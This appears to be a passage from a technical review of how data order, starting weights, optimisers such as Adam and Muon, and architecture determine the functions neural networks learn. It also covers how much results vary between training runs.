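
A shared start helped more than a shared order, but neither was necessary. Between different base models, the effect became much weaker but remained detectable, so the earlier finding that it generally disappears is too strong for these small models. The advantage of a shared start may be specific to Pythia. In a similar test on OLMo models with about a billion weights, Tang and colleagues varied the training corpus instead of the order. With only the start shared, 37% of students were above every control, the same as with neither shared, compared with 48% when only the corpus was shared.

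These experiments don't support a general ranking of data order and starting weights. The two contribute about equally to the spread of scores, but one can matter more than the other for a particular property.

### Ordering the data on purpose

Training data can be shuffled at random or presented in a deliberate order, called a curriculum, which traditionally runs from easy examples to hard ones. The order can have large effects. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can steer what a network learns by reordering the training data, without altering any of it.

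The results from Nishida and colleagues don't fit a simple easy-to-hard curriculum. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the hardest-to-predict fifth of the texts accounted for about 25% of the influence in the middle of training, but only about 20% early and late. Science and computing texts became more prominent among the most influential texts later in training. Nishida and colleagues see this as support for the common practice of adding more mathematics and code towards the end, but they didn't test whether changing the order of the data improved the model. Their measure shows which texts pointed towards the weights this run eventually reached, and a different order might have led to better weights.

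Language-model developers now often pretrain in stages, with a long first stage on a broad mixture followed by shorter ones with more high-quality text. The two-minibatch example suggests why the timing of the high-quality text is a compromise. The model is less likely to lose what it learns from late data, because less training follows, but those data also change the weights less if the learning rate has already fallen.

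Data at the beginning of training can have lasting effects too. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained language models for 500 steps on meaningless strings of interleaved brackets before 10,000 steps of ordinary pretraining. They reset the optimiser in between, so the bracket phase could affect later training only through the weights. They gave control models 500 extra steps of ordinary text instead.

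The bracket phase raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture. The mean gain in those nine was 1.6 points. The bracket phase beat the additional ordinary text in ten of the 12. For a model with 3 billion weights, the benefit lasted through 100 billion tokens of pretraining, by which time the brackets made up only about 1% of the steps. Most combinations were run only once, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

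Yamaguchi and colleagues found that benchmark scores improved only with the synthetic tasks that made models better at retrieving information from far back in the text. They found no consistent evidence for an earlier explanation, that models learn something about grammar from brackets because both have nested structure. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the bracket phase adds data that the standard recipe lacks. Isolating it would require comparing these models with ones trained on the same brackets later or mixed in with the text.

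Yang and Park came closer to testing stage order. They trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The models formed internal maps from these statements. When the researchers left out every statement relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, the models formed two separate maps.

Yang and Park then trained these models further on the missing mixed statements. The two maps blurred into each other but did not merge. To test the models, the researchers taught them to calculate angles between cities within each group, then asked for angles that involved both groups. None of the 25 runs scored above the range the researchers treated as failure. Of the 278 models that saw mixed statements from the start, 62 scored above it, so early exposure made success possible but far from certain.

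The architecture could hold a merged map, because when Yang and Park trained a split model to imitate the internal activity of a successful one, its score on angles between the groups rose. The failure therefore came from how training proceeded. The pattern resembles a critical learning period, an early stage when missing experience is hard to make up later, but the experiment did not vary the timing finely enough to locate one. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 10,000 to 100,000 of Pythia's training a "critical learning phase", but they mean only that most of the improvement happened then. They did not test whether a model could catch up afterwards.

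Data can also come too early to have much effect. Tang and colleagues gave number lists from a single teacher to checkpoints from different points in Pythia's pretraining. When the teacher came from late in pretraining, the lists generally produced a stronger animal preference in later checkpoints than in earlier ones.

### Traces of when a model learned something

The order of training can affect a model's internal activity even when that order is irrelevant to the task. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model couldn't use facts from its earlier training. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another.

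Afterwards they recorded the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, while it processed questions about each person. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six groups lay roughly on a straight line, in the order the model had trained on them. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell people in the first group from people in the last. The probe was right about 90% of the time, even for people it had not seen during its own training.

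Several checks support the link to training order. When all six groups were mixed from the beginning, the probe did no better than chance (50%). Training on an earlier group again at the end moved it to the "most recent" end of the line. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of the activations did not fully account for the result. The model could also learn to report the training stage, with about 80% accuracy on names left out of that extra training.

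A group's position on the line depends on how much the model trained on it as well as when. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five moved that group further towards the recent end. The direction of the line was similar in separate fine-tuning runs with different data, which suggests that it may already have existed in the pretrained model.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. By the end, it had been trained on every group equally recently, and nothing in the objective rewarded distinguishing between them. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance, with most of the drop in the first few epochs. The researchers suggest that nothing pushes gradient descent to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task. The experiment used sharply separated stages of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show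 that a model retains similar information about the order of its shuffled pretraining data.

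## How the optimiser and the architecture select a solution

Unlike the starting weights and the data order, which change from run to run, the optimiser and the architecture are part of the recipe. Their influence is therefore common to every run, and anyone hoping to derive a model without training it would start with them. The data alone don't determine the function, because a network with more weights than its training examples can constrain can usually fit every example in infinitely many ways, and these can give different answers on new inputs.

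### One example, two optimisers

The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits a single training example with input (2, 1) and target 1 perfectly whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 3) all satisfy this equation. On the new input (0, 1) the model outputs w₂, so those three solutions predict 0, 1 and 3.

With a squared loss, the gradient is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), so gradient descent changes w₁ twice as fast as w₂. If both weights start at zero, they stay in a 2:1 ratio until they reach (0.4, 0.2), where the model fits the example.

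Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each weight's gradient to set the direction. Here both weights rise together and reach (1/3, 1/3), as long as the steps become small enough not to overshoot. Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam, which divides its running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, Adam would divide each gradient by its absolute value, which leaves only the sign.

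Gradient descent and sign descent trained the same model on the same example from the same starting weights, and both reached zero loss. But on the input (0, 1), gradient descent's solution predicts 0.2 and sign descent's predicts 0.33. Each solution is the smallest by a different measure. Gradient descent's solution has the smaller Euclidean length (0.447 against 0.471), while the largest weight is smaller in sign descent's solution (0.333 against 0.4).

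### What holds for linear regression

The result for gradient descent is general. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, consider linear models with a squared loss, or any other loss that is lowest exactly at the target. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution nearest to its starting point w₀:

w_∞ = argmin ‖w − w₀‖₂ over all w with w·x_i = y_i for every example i

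When training starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. As in the earlier regression with three weights, the order of the data doesn't change which solution training reaches. Neither do the learning rate, the batch size or, if training starts from zero, momentum (carrying over part of the previous step). If the two-weight model starts at (1, 0) instead, it ends at (0.6, −0.2) and predicts −0.2 on the new input.

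An optimiser that takes the steepest step under some measure of length does not always reach the smallest solution by that measure, so sign descent cannot be assumed to always reach the solution with the smallest largest weight. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample in which they fitted two examples with three weights, using a relative of gradient descent that takes the steepest step under the ℓ4/3 norm. The solution it reached depended on the step size, and even with vanishingly small steps it was not the smallest under that norm.

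### What holds for classification

A linear classifier uses weights w to tell two classes apart. Let y = +1 or −1 be the label of an example x, and let z = y(w·x), which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), falls towards zero as z grows but never reaches it. If some weights classify every example correctly (the data are then called linearly separable), doubling those weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction can settle. The direction alone determines how the model classifies any input.

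Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where it settles. For any linearly separable data, any starting weights, a small enough fixed learning rate, and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail like the logistic one, they proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where ŵ = argmin ‖w‖² subject to y_n(w·x_n) ≥ 1 for every n

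The remainder ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the direction. The vector ŵ maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training examples. Each example's contribution to the gradient scales roughly as e^(−z), so as the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient.

Unlike in regression, the starting weights do not affect the limit. But the error in the direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it. A real training run may stop well before it reaches the solution in the theorem.

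For classification, the optimiser's measure of length, or norm, does determine the solution. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm leads to the largest margin in that norm, given small enough steps. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1), labelled "yes". Gradient descent's weights then converge to the direction (2, 1), and sign descent's to (1, 1). A new input (−1, 1.5) scores −0.5 with the gradient descent weights and 0.5 with the sign descent weights, so the first classifier labels it "no" and the second "yes".

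### Adam and Muon

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that when Adam uses all the data at every step, it tends towards the largest margin in the L∞ norm, as sign descent does. This norm measures a set of weights by the size of its largest member. The theorem omits Adam's stability constant, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Under an earlier theorem that includes the constant, Adam tends towards the largest L2 (Euclidean) margin, as gradient descent does, because the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant. But in the 2024 experiments, Adam did not reach the largest L2 margin with or without the constant, so the theorem that omits it better describes runs of ordinary length.

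Batch size can also change which solution the optimiser selects. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained linear classifiers on four examples, each with entries of equal absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam converged to the largest L∞ margin when each step used all four examples, and to the largest L2 margin when each step used one. With one such example per step, every weight's squared gradient is the same size, so dividing by its root scales all the weights' updates equally. On other data, single-example Adam tends towards a margin that depends on the data. Plain gradient descent favours the largest L2 margin at any batch size.

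Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix can stretch its inputs by different amounts in different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. According to *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025), an exact version of this method leads to the largest margin in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

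Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so in practice Muon divides the gradient by its size plus a constant of 0.0000001, then approximates the result with five rounds of a polynomial formula. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that these shortcuts change the limit to the one that gradient descent reaches. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the division leaves it close to zero, where the polynomial is almost a straight line through zero, so Muon's step becomes proportional to the gradient. The paper illustrates this with a single example, a 2×2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The diagonal of gradient descent's solution points in the direction (0.4, 0.2) and that of exact Muon's in the direction (1/3, 1/3), the same numbers as in the two-weight regression.

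This theorem's practical relevance is doubtful because, with the default settings, no momentum and inputs of length 1, it requires a learning rate below one billionth, far smaller than anyone uses for a language model. The result is better evidence that limits are fragile than that Muon behaves like gradient descent in ordinary use.

| Method, for linear classifiers on separable data | Margin it maximises in the limit | Main condition |
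|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 | Small enough learning rate |
| Adam, all data in each step | L∞ | No stability constant, falling learning rate |
| Adam, one example per step | Depends on the data (L2 in the four-example test) | The same |
| Muon with exact singular values | Spectral | Falling learning rate |
| Muon as implemented | L2 | Very small fixed learning rate |

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended several of these results to networks with many layers. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For smooth homogeneous networks, they found the L2 preference for gradient descent with momentum, the L∞ preference for Adam without its constant, and a spectral preference for exact Muon. Their conclusion is weaker than the earlier ones,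 because the weights tend towards a point that satisfies only the local conditions for a largest margin. A deep network can have many such points, and the margin at the one it approaches need not be the largest overall. They also assume that the learning rate falls and that the direction of the weights converges.

The theorems identify the exact solution for linear models, but they only narrow the possible solutions for deep networks. The starting weights and the data order can still determine which of these a run approaches.

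### Optimisers that fit the same data differently

The strongest experimental evidence that the optimiser can change the function a network learns comes from *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). The experiment used a small linear network with seven input channels and seven output channels, joined by one shared hidden layer. Each channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task was to turn each number into a particular output vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output channel pairs.

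Two networks, one trained with SGD and the other with a simplified Muon that uses exact singular values, both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers for unseen pairs, but the Muon network mostly did not. The SGD network had learned a solution shared across the pairs, and its hidden layer used about four dimensions, the number the task needs. The Muon network's hidden layer used many more, which suggests that it had memorised each pair separately.

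One proposed explanation for why gradient descent and Muon reach different solutions is the order in which they learn. In linear networks with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then adds weaker ones one at a time, so it passes through simple solutions before complicated ones. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed, which is faster but skips the stage at which a simple shared solution would have been enough.

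Learning simple things first isn't always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with an extra bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. They then tested them on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, and the one trained with full Muon more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon had the advantage instead, because the pixel had become the strongest pattern and SGD learned it first. The result may also depend on which optimiser Muon is compared with. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) favours Muon, but compares it with Adam rather than SGD.

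Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they lead to. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, from identical starting weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another's gradients, used fewer dimensions for their internal activity than networks trained with SGD or AdamW, and forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to methodological contributions, and they stopped training by test error rather than at equal loss. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than the channel experiment for the claim that equally good fits can differ.

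Language models trained on ordinary text, however, can perform similarly even when different optimisers give them different weights. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, on the same data in the same order, then compared their losses on 20,480 batches of unseen text. After 10,000 steps, the Muon model's loss on almost any batch was close to the Adam model's loss minus 0.07, so its advantage was about the same on easy and hard batches. The result held for models with 124 million, 700 million and 4.5 billion weights, even though the weights and internal activity of models trained with different optimisers grew less alike during training.

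Changing the training data had a much larger effect. The pattern did not appear when Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on web text with one trained on scientific papers or program code. When all the models had trained on web text, the pattern was weaker in tests on papers or code, and it never clearly emerged on random tokens.

This is good evidence that the choice of optimiser doesn't change the broad profile of difficulty on familiar text. It is weaker evidence about single predictions, because an average over a batch can hide many disagreements about individual tokens. It also fits the channel experiment, where the two networks agreed on the kinds of input they had trained on and differed on the rest. For current systems, how much the choice of optimiser matters depends mostly on comparisons within one small family. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring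 language models on one index, and every optimiser the developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

### What learning rate and batch size add

The learning rate can rule out some solutions. The growth rule for small differences implies that gradient descent moves away from a minimum if the learning rate times the curvature there is greater than 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, it cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 4.

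In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x with target output x and loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the curvature at a solution is w₁² + w₂². Gradient descent with very small steps from (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0) leads to (2.06, 0.49), where the curvature is 4.47. With a step size of η = 0.5, that solution is unstable, and gradient descent from the same start oscillates before settling near (1.46, 0.68), where the curvature is 2.61.

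The noise from small batches can also move a run out of a narrow valley. Pascanu and colleagues recount the long-standing argument that this is why small-batch training often generalises better than training on all the data at once, since flat minima should correspond to simpler descriptions of the data. They also note doubts about whether flatness is well defined. The last example illustrates the problem, because its two solutions compute exactly the same function but have different curvatures. The learning rate and batch size also control how much of the starting scale remains after training, as the ResNet-9 experiments showed.

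### What random weights already favour

Before training, an architecture makes some functions more likely than others. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and "no" otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four input combinations. If all 16 were equally likely, each would come up 6.25% of the time. But when w₁, w₂ and b are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, "always yes" comes up 27.7% of the time, as does "always no". The rule "yes if exactly one input is 1" never comes up, because a single unit can't compute it.

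This preference extends to inputs outside the training data. Suppose the training set S assigns "yes" to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and leaves (1, 1) open. Two functions fit, "always yes" and "yes unless both inputs are 1". Among random units that fit the three examples, the probability of a function f is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the probability that they fit S. For "always yes" this is 0.277/0.292, or about 95%. No optimiser was involved, and yet the architecture and the distribution of its random weights have nearly settled the answer. Gradient descent with a logistic loss also ends at "always yes" here, from any start, since that is the largest-margin solution.

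Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the same comparison for real networks. P_B is the Bayesian posterior probability of a function, given that it fits the data, with the distribution of functions under random weights as the prior. P_SGD is the probability that training with SGD or one of its variants ends at that function. Mingard estimated and compared the two for a range of architectures and data sets. They correlated "remarkably well", and P_B strongly favoured simple functions with low error. Mingard concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, while SGD adds second-order differences that depend on the hyperparameters.

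If that is right, a search that uses no gradients should also find networks that generalise. Chiang and colleagues reported such networks in 2023, and claimed in their paper's subtitle that neural network generalisation "can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent". Searches of this kind are hard to scale up, because random weights rarely fit a large training set. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each of 30 yes-or-no labels right, only about one network in a billion would fit them all. The dispute continues. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) addresses the question, and *Deep lifts* (2026) claims in its subtitle that neural networks "can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer".

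### How much selecting is left for the optimiser

The channel experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture alone selects the solution. Both networks had the same architecture and training data, and both fitted the data perfectly, so they had the same P_B. Only the optimiser could explain why one solved the unseen pairs and the other didn't. An early study of the random-weights view, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), had already noted possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from Bayesian sampling.

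The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mingard asks why networks generalise at all when they could fit almost anything, and the architecture may well be the larger part of that answer. But someone who wants to know how a particular model will treat an unusual input can't ignore the second-order differences, which may be what distinguishes it from another model with the same accuracy.

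Even if P_SGD and P_B agreed perfectly, no one could derive a particular model, because training would still draw one function at random from a known distribution. In the example with three "yes" answers, the best forecast would be right 95% of the time. But when the data leave many functions with similar probabilities, knowing the distribution would help little in predicting the result of the next run.

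It isn't always clear where the architecture ends and the optimiser begins, either. Pascanu and colleagues discuss a method that raises each weight to a power before the network uses it. Weights near zero then grow slowly, so training favours solutions in which most weights are close to zero. They argue that the optimiser can produce the same effect without a change to the architecture, by taking smaller steps for smaller weights. Training favoured sparse solutions in the earlier model whose coefficients were differences of squares for much the same reason. A claim that the architecture mostly determines which solution training finds therefore assumes a particular way of writing the network down and an optimiser that treats the weights in a standard way.

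### Very wide networks

The best case for deriving a model from its recipe comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. As the layers get wider, each weight has to move less to fit the data. With a suitable random start, the movements become so small that a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

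The gradient here is with respect to the weights. The model is still a complicated function of its input, but a linear function of its weights, and linear models are solvable. The important quantity is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a gradient step on the example x′ changes the output for x. Let X be the training inputs, y their targets and f₀ the untrained network. Under gradient descent with a squared loss and very small steps, the output at time t is

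f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−K(X, X) t)) (y − f₀(X))

After long training the exponential term vanishes, which leaves

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The two-weight regression is linear in its weights, so the equation is exact. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. For the training input (2, 1), K(X, X) = 2² + 1² = 5, and for the new input (0, 1), K(x, X) = 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1. The untrained model outputs zero, so the final prediction is 1 × (1/5) × 1 = 0.2, the same value that gradient descent reached step by step.

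In the infinite-width limit, K can be calculated from the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, and it no longer depends on the particular random draw. For the kinds of network the theory covers, this makes it possible to derive the trained function from the recipe without running any training steps. The calculation can still take a lot of compute. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix K(X, X) has 2.5 billion entries, and the calculation has to invert it or do something equivalent.

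The equation also depends on the seed through the untrained output f₀, which is random and, in the standard version of the limit, stays random however wide the network is. Training removes this randomness on the training inputs but only partly on new ones. The recipe then fixes a bell-curve distribution of predictions for each new input, with a calculable mean and spread. It fixes a single function only if the network's output starts at zero.

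The equation requires a very wide network, a particular scaling of the random start, a squared loss, plain gradient descent with tiny steps and an invertible K. Using Adam would change the equation. Above all, K must stay constant, which means that the network's internal features don't change during training. Zhang and colleagues checked this in their language models by comparing the weights and internal activity with their starting values. By step 5,000, both had moved far from those values with every optimiser, so the equation doesn't describe these models.

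A different scaling of the weights leads to another infinite-width limit, in which features do change. Theorists can write equations for the distribution of neurons in this limit, but in general there is no comparable formula for the final function. Run-to-run variation still shrinks as networks approach this limit. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), by Vyas and colleagues, compared networks of different widths on image and language tasks. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a greatly enlarged version of CIFAR-10, this agreement lasted throughout training at realistic widths.

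The variance due to the starting weights fell in inverse proportion to width, so making a network four times as wide would halve the standard deviation between seeds. If this held everywhere, the behaviour of a wide enough network would barely depend on the seed, and one run would be enough to show what the recipe produces.

The agreement broke down on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues found that, on ImageNet and language modelling, networks of finite width departed further from the wide-network behaviour as training went on. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removes the variation due to their starting weights, but the averages still performed worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also differ from wide ones systematically. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in their language models. Halving the width from 768 to 384 left the profile of easy and hard text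 nearly unchanged, but at a width of 64 the profile was different.

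## Which behaviours repeat when training is rerun

Two runs of the same recipe produce models with different weights but usually almost the same average loss. Their benchmark scores may differ by a few points, and on unfamiliar inputs one model can succeed where the other fails completely.

### Average loss

A language model's loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A common form of scaling law describes how this average falls as models grow:

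L(N) = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of weights and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants A and α to a series of small models and then extend the curve to larger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.3 and that A/N^α is 1.5 for some model. Doubling N multiplies that part by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so the loss falls by about 0.28.

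Rerunning the recipe changes the loss far less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss of the 300-million-weight models had a standard deviation of 0.0082 between seeds, about a thirtieth of the drop in this example. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*), so the forecasts rely on reruns giving similar losses.

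The agreement holds only among runs that converge. Three of the eight runs in *Through the Looking Glass* did not converge, and their results were far from the rest.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores vary more between runs because a benchmark has far fewer questions than a test text has tokens, and it usually marks each answer right or wrong. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-weight transformer on 100 billion tokens, using eight different seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and by 1–3 points on other tests in this group. They varied more on tests where the model has to write out an answer, with differences of up to 8 and 9 points on two that rely heavily on retrieving facts from a document.

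Allen-Zhu then fixed the data order and varied only the starting weights. The scores still varied substantially, except for HellaSwag (a test of choosing a sensible continuation) and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which were relatively stable.

A 2-point gain for a new architecture could therefore come from a different random seed, and Allen-Zhu concludes that most architectural comparisons at this scale are not statistically meaningful.

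Scores can also agree because every model fails. In one test, a short text gives three people's birth years and says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Every architecture scored between 30% and 36%, about the same as guessing among the three years.

### Predictions on single examples

One model can score higher than another on a benchmark without being better overall, because it happens to get more of the particular test questions right. Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* separates this kind of luck from real differences in quality. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He split the 10,000 test images into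 two halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so the lucky runs had not produced better models.

Whether a run classifies one test image correctly is almost independent of whether it classifies another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the runs would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. In the whole test set, Jordan found only five pairs of images that departed from independence by more than 2%. The training recipe seems to fix the probability that a run classifies a given image correctly, but not whether any particular run does.

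If the errors are independent, the variance of the error rate on n test images is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i)

where ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess is the real difference in quality between runs. Jordan estimates it at 0.033 points, which is how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. He made the same estimate for other kinds of training:

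| Training | Standard deviation on the test set, in points | Estimated real variation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned to spot paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned to spot paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times. Some BERT-Large runs really are better than others, so it makes sense to train several and keep the best. With BERT-Base, the same strategy would mostly select runs that happened to do well on the questions used to choose among them.

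Jordan connects the disagreements between runs to class-wise calibration, a property that other researchers had discovered. If the recipe is calibrated, then among the images that 70% of runs label "cat" and 30% label "dog", 70% really are cats and 30% are dogs. A randomly chosen run is wrong about one of these images with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two randomly chosen runs disagree about it with the same probability. Both probabilities are 2q(1 − q) for any share q, so across a whole test set, two runs should disagree about as often as either is wrong. This fits the earlier finding that CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images after 128 epochs, since Jordan's networks were wrong on about 5.6% after 64.

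With two classes, calibration also makes it possible to calculate how much test scores vary between runs without rerunning training. If the real variation is negligible, the variance is the average error rate divided by twice the number of test images. A recipe with a 10% error rate should have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points on 10,000 test images and 0.71 points on 1,000. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the differences between them.

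### How language-model predictions converge and diverge

Two language models can favour the same next token but give it different probabilities. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured these differences with the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_s p(s) ln( p(s) / p′(s) )

Here p(s) and p′(s) are the probabilities that two runs give to token s. The divergence is zero if the runs agree exactly. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other gives them 0.75 and 0.25, it is about 0.14. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of runs and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens of text. They used five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found four phases:

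| Phase | Training steps | How the runs compare |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | All give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so they are fairly similar |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | All learn how common each token is, whatever the context, and become much more similar |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | All begin to use context, but in different ways |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | The larger models gradually become more similar again |

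The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two contexts, each with two possible tokens, one of them correct, and both runs start by giving every token a probability of 0.5. One run then raises the correct token's probability to 0.9 in the first context only, and the other does the same in the second context only. The average loss of each run falls from 0.69 to 0.40, while the average KL divergence between them rises from zero to 0.44. Once both runs have learned both contexts, the divergence returns to zero.

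In the last phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. Reconvergence began at about the time the models became better at using earlier text, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

Agreement between runs varied widely by type of word. The runs came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare words were further apart after training than before. The untrained models all gave every word nearly the same probability, and training then had few chances to correct their predictions for rare words.

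The same broad pattern appeared when the researchers tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, although their saved checkpoints begin too late to show the first two phases. All the text was in English. The early phases also overlap with learning-rate warm-up, which may affect the timing of those phases.

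### Unfamiliar inputs

Runs differ more when the test inputs are unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and estimated their real variation on several test sets. The variation was 0.034 points on the standard test photographs and 0.071 on a newer set collected to resemble them, but 0.257 on a set of sketches. At that level, about one pair of networks in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point on sketches in general. He does not know why the variation rises as the test data become less like the training data. Plausibly, the training data restrict the function much less for inputs they don't cover, as in the two-weight regression.

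By 2020, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen) had reported large differences of this kind in language models. Its BERT models had similar scores on the ordinary test set but generalised very differently, including on tests of syntax. Such a test might check whether a model can recognise that "the judge thanked the clerk" does not imply that the clerk thanked the judge. A model that only checks whether two sentences contain the same words would get this wrong, and an ordinary test set might contain too few such cases to reveal the problem.

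D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem the same year in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently in ways that matter in use. Choosing the model with the best test score therefore does little to determine behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

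### Abilities that appear in only some runs

Differences between runs on unfamiliar inputs can be all-or-nothing. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two separate groups by accuracy, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't.

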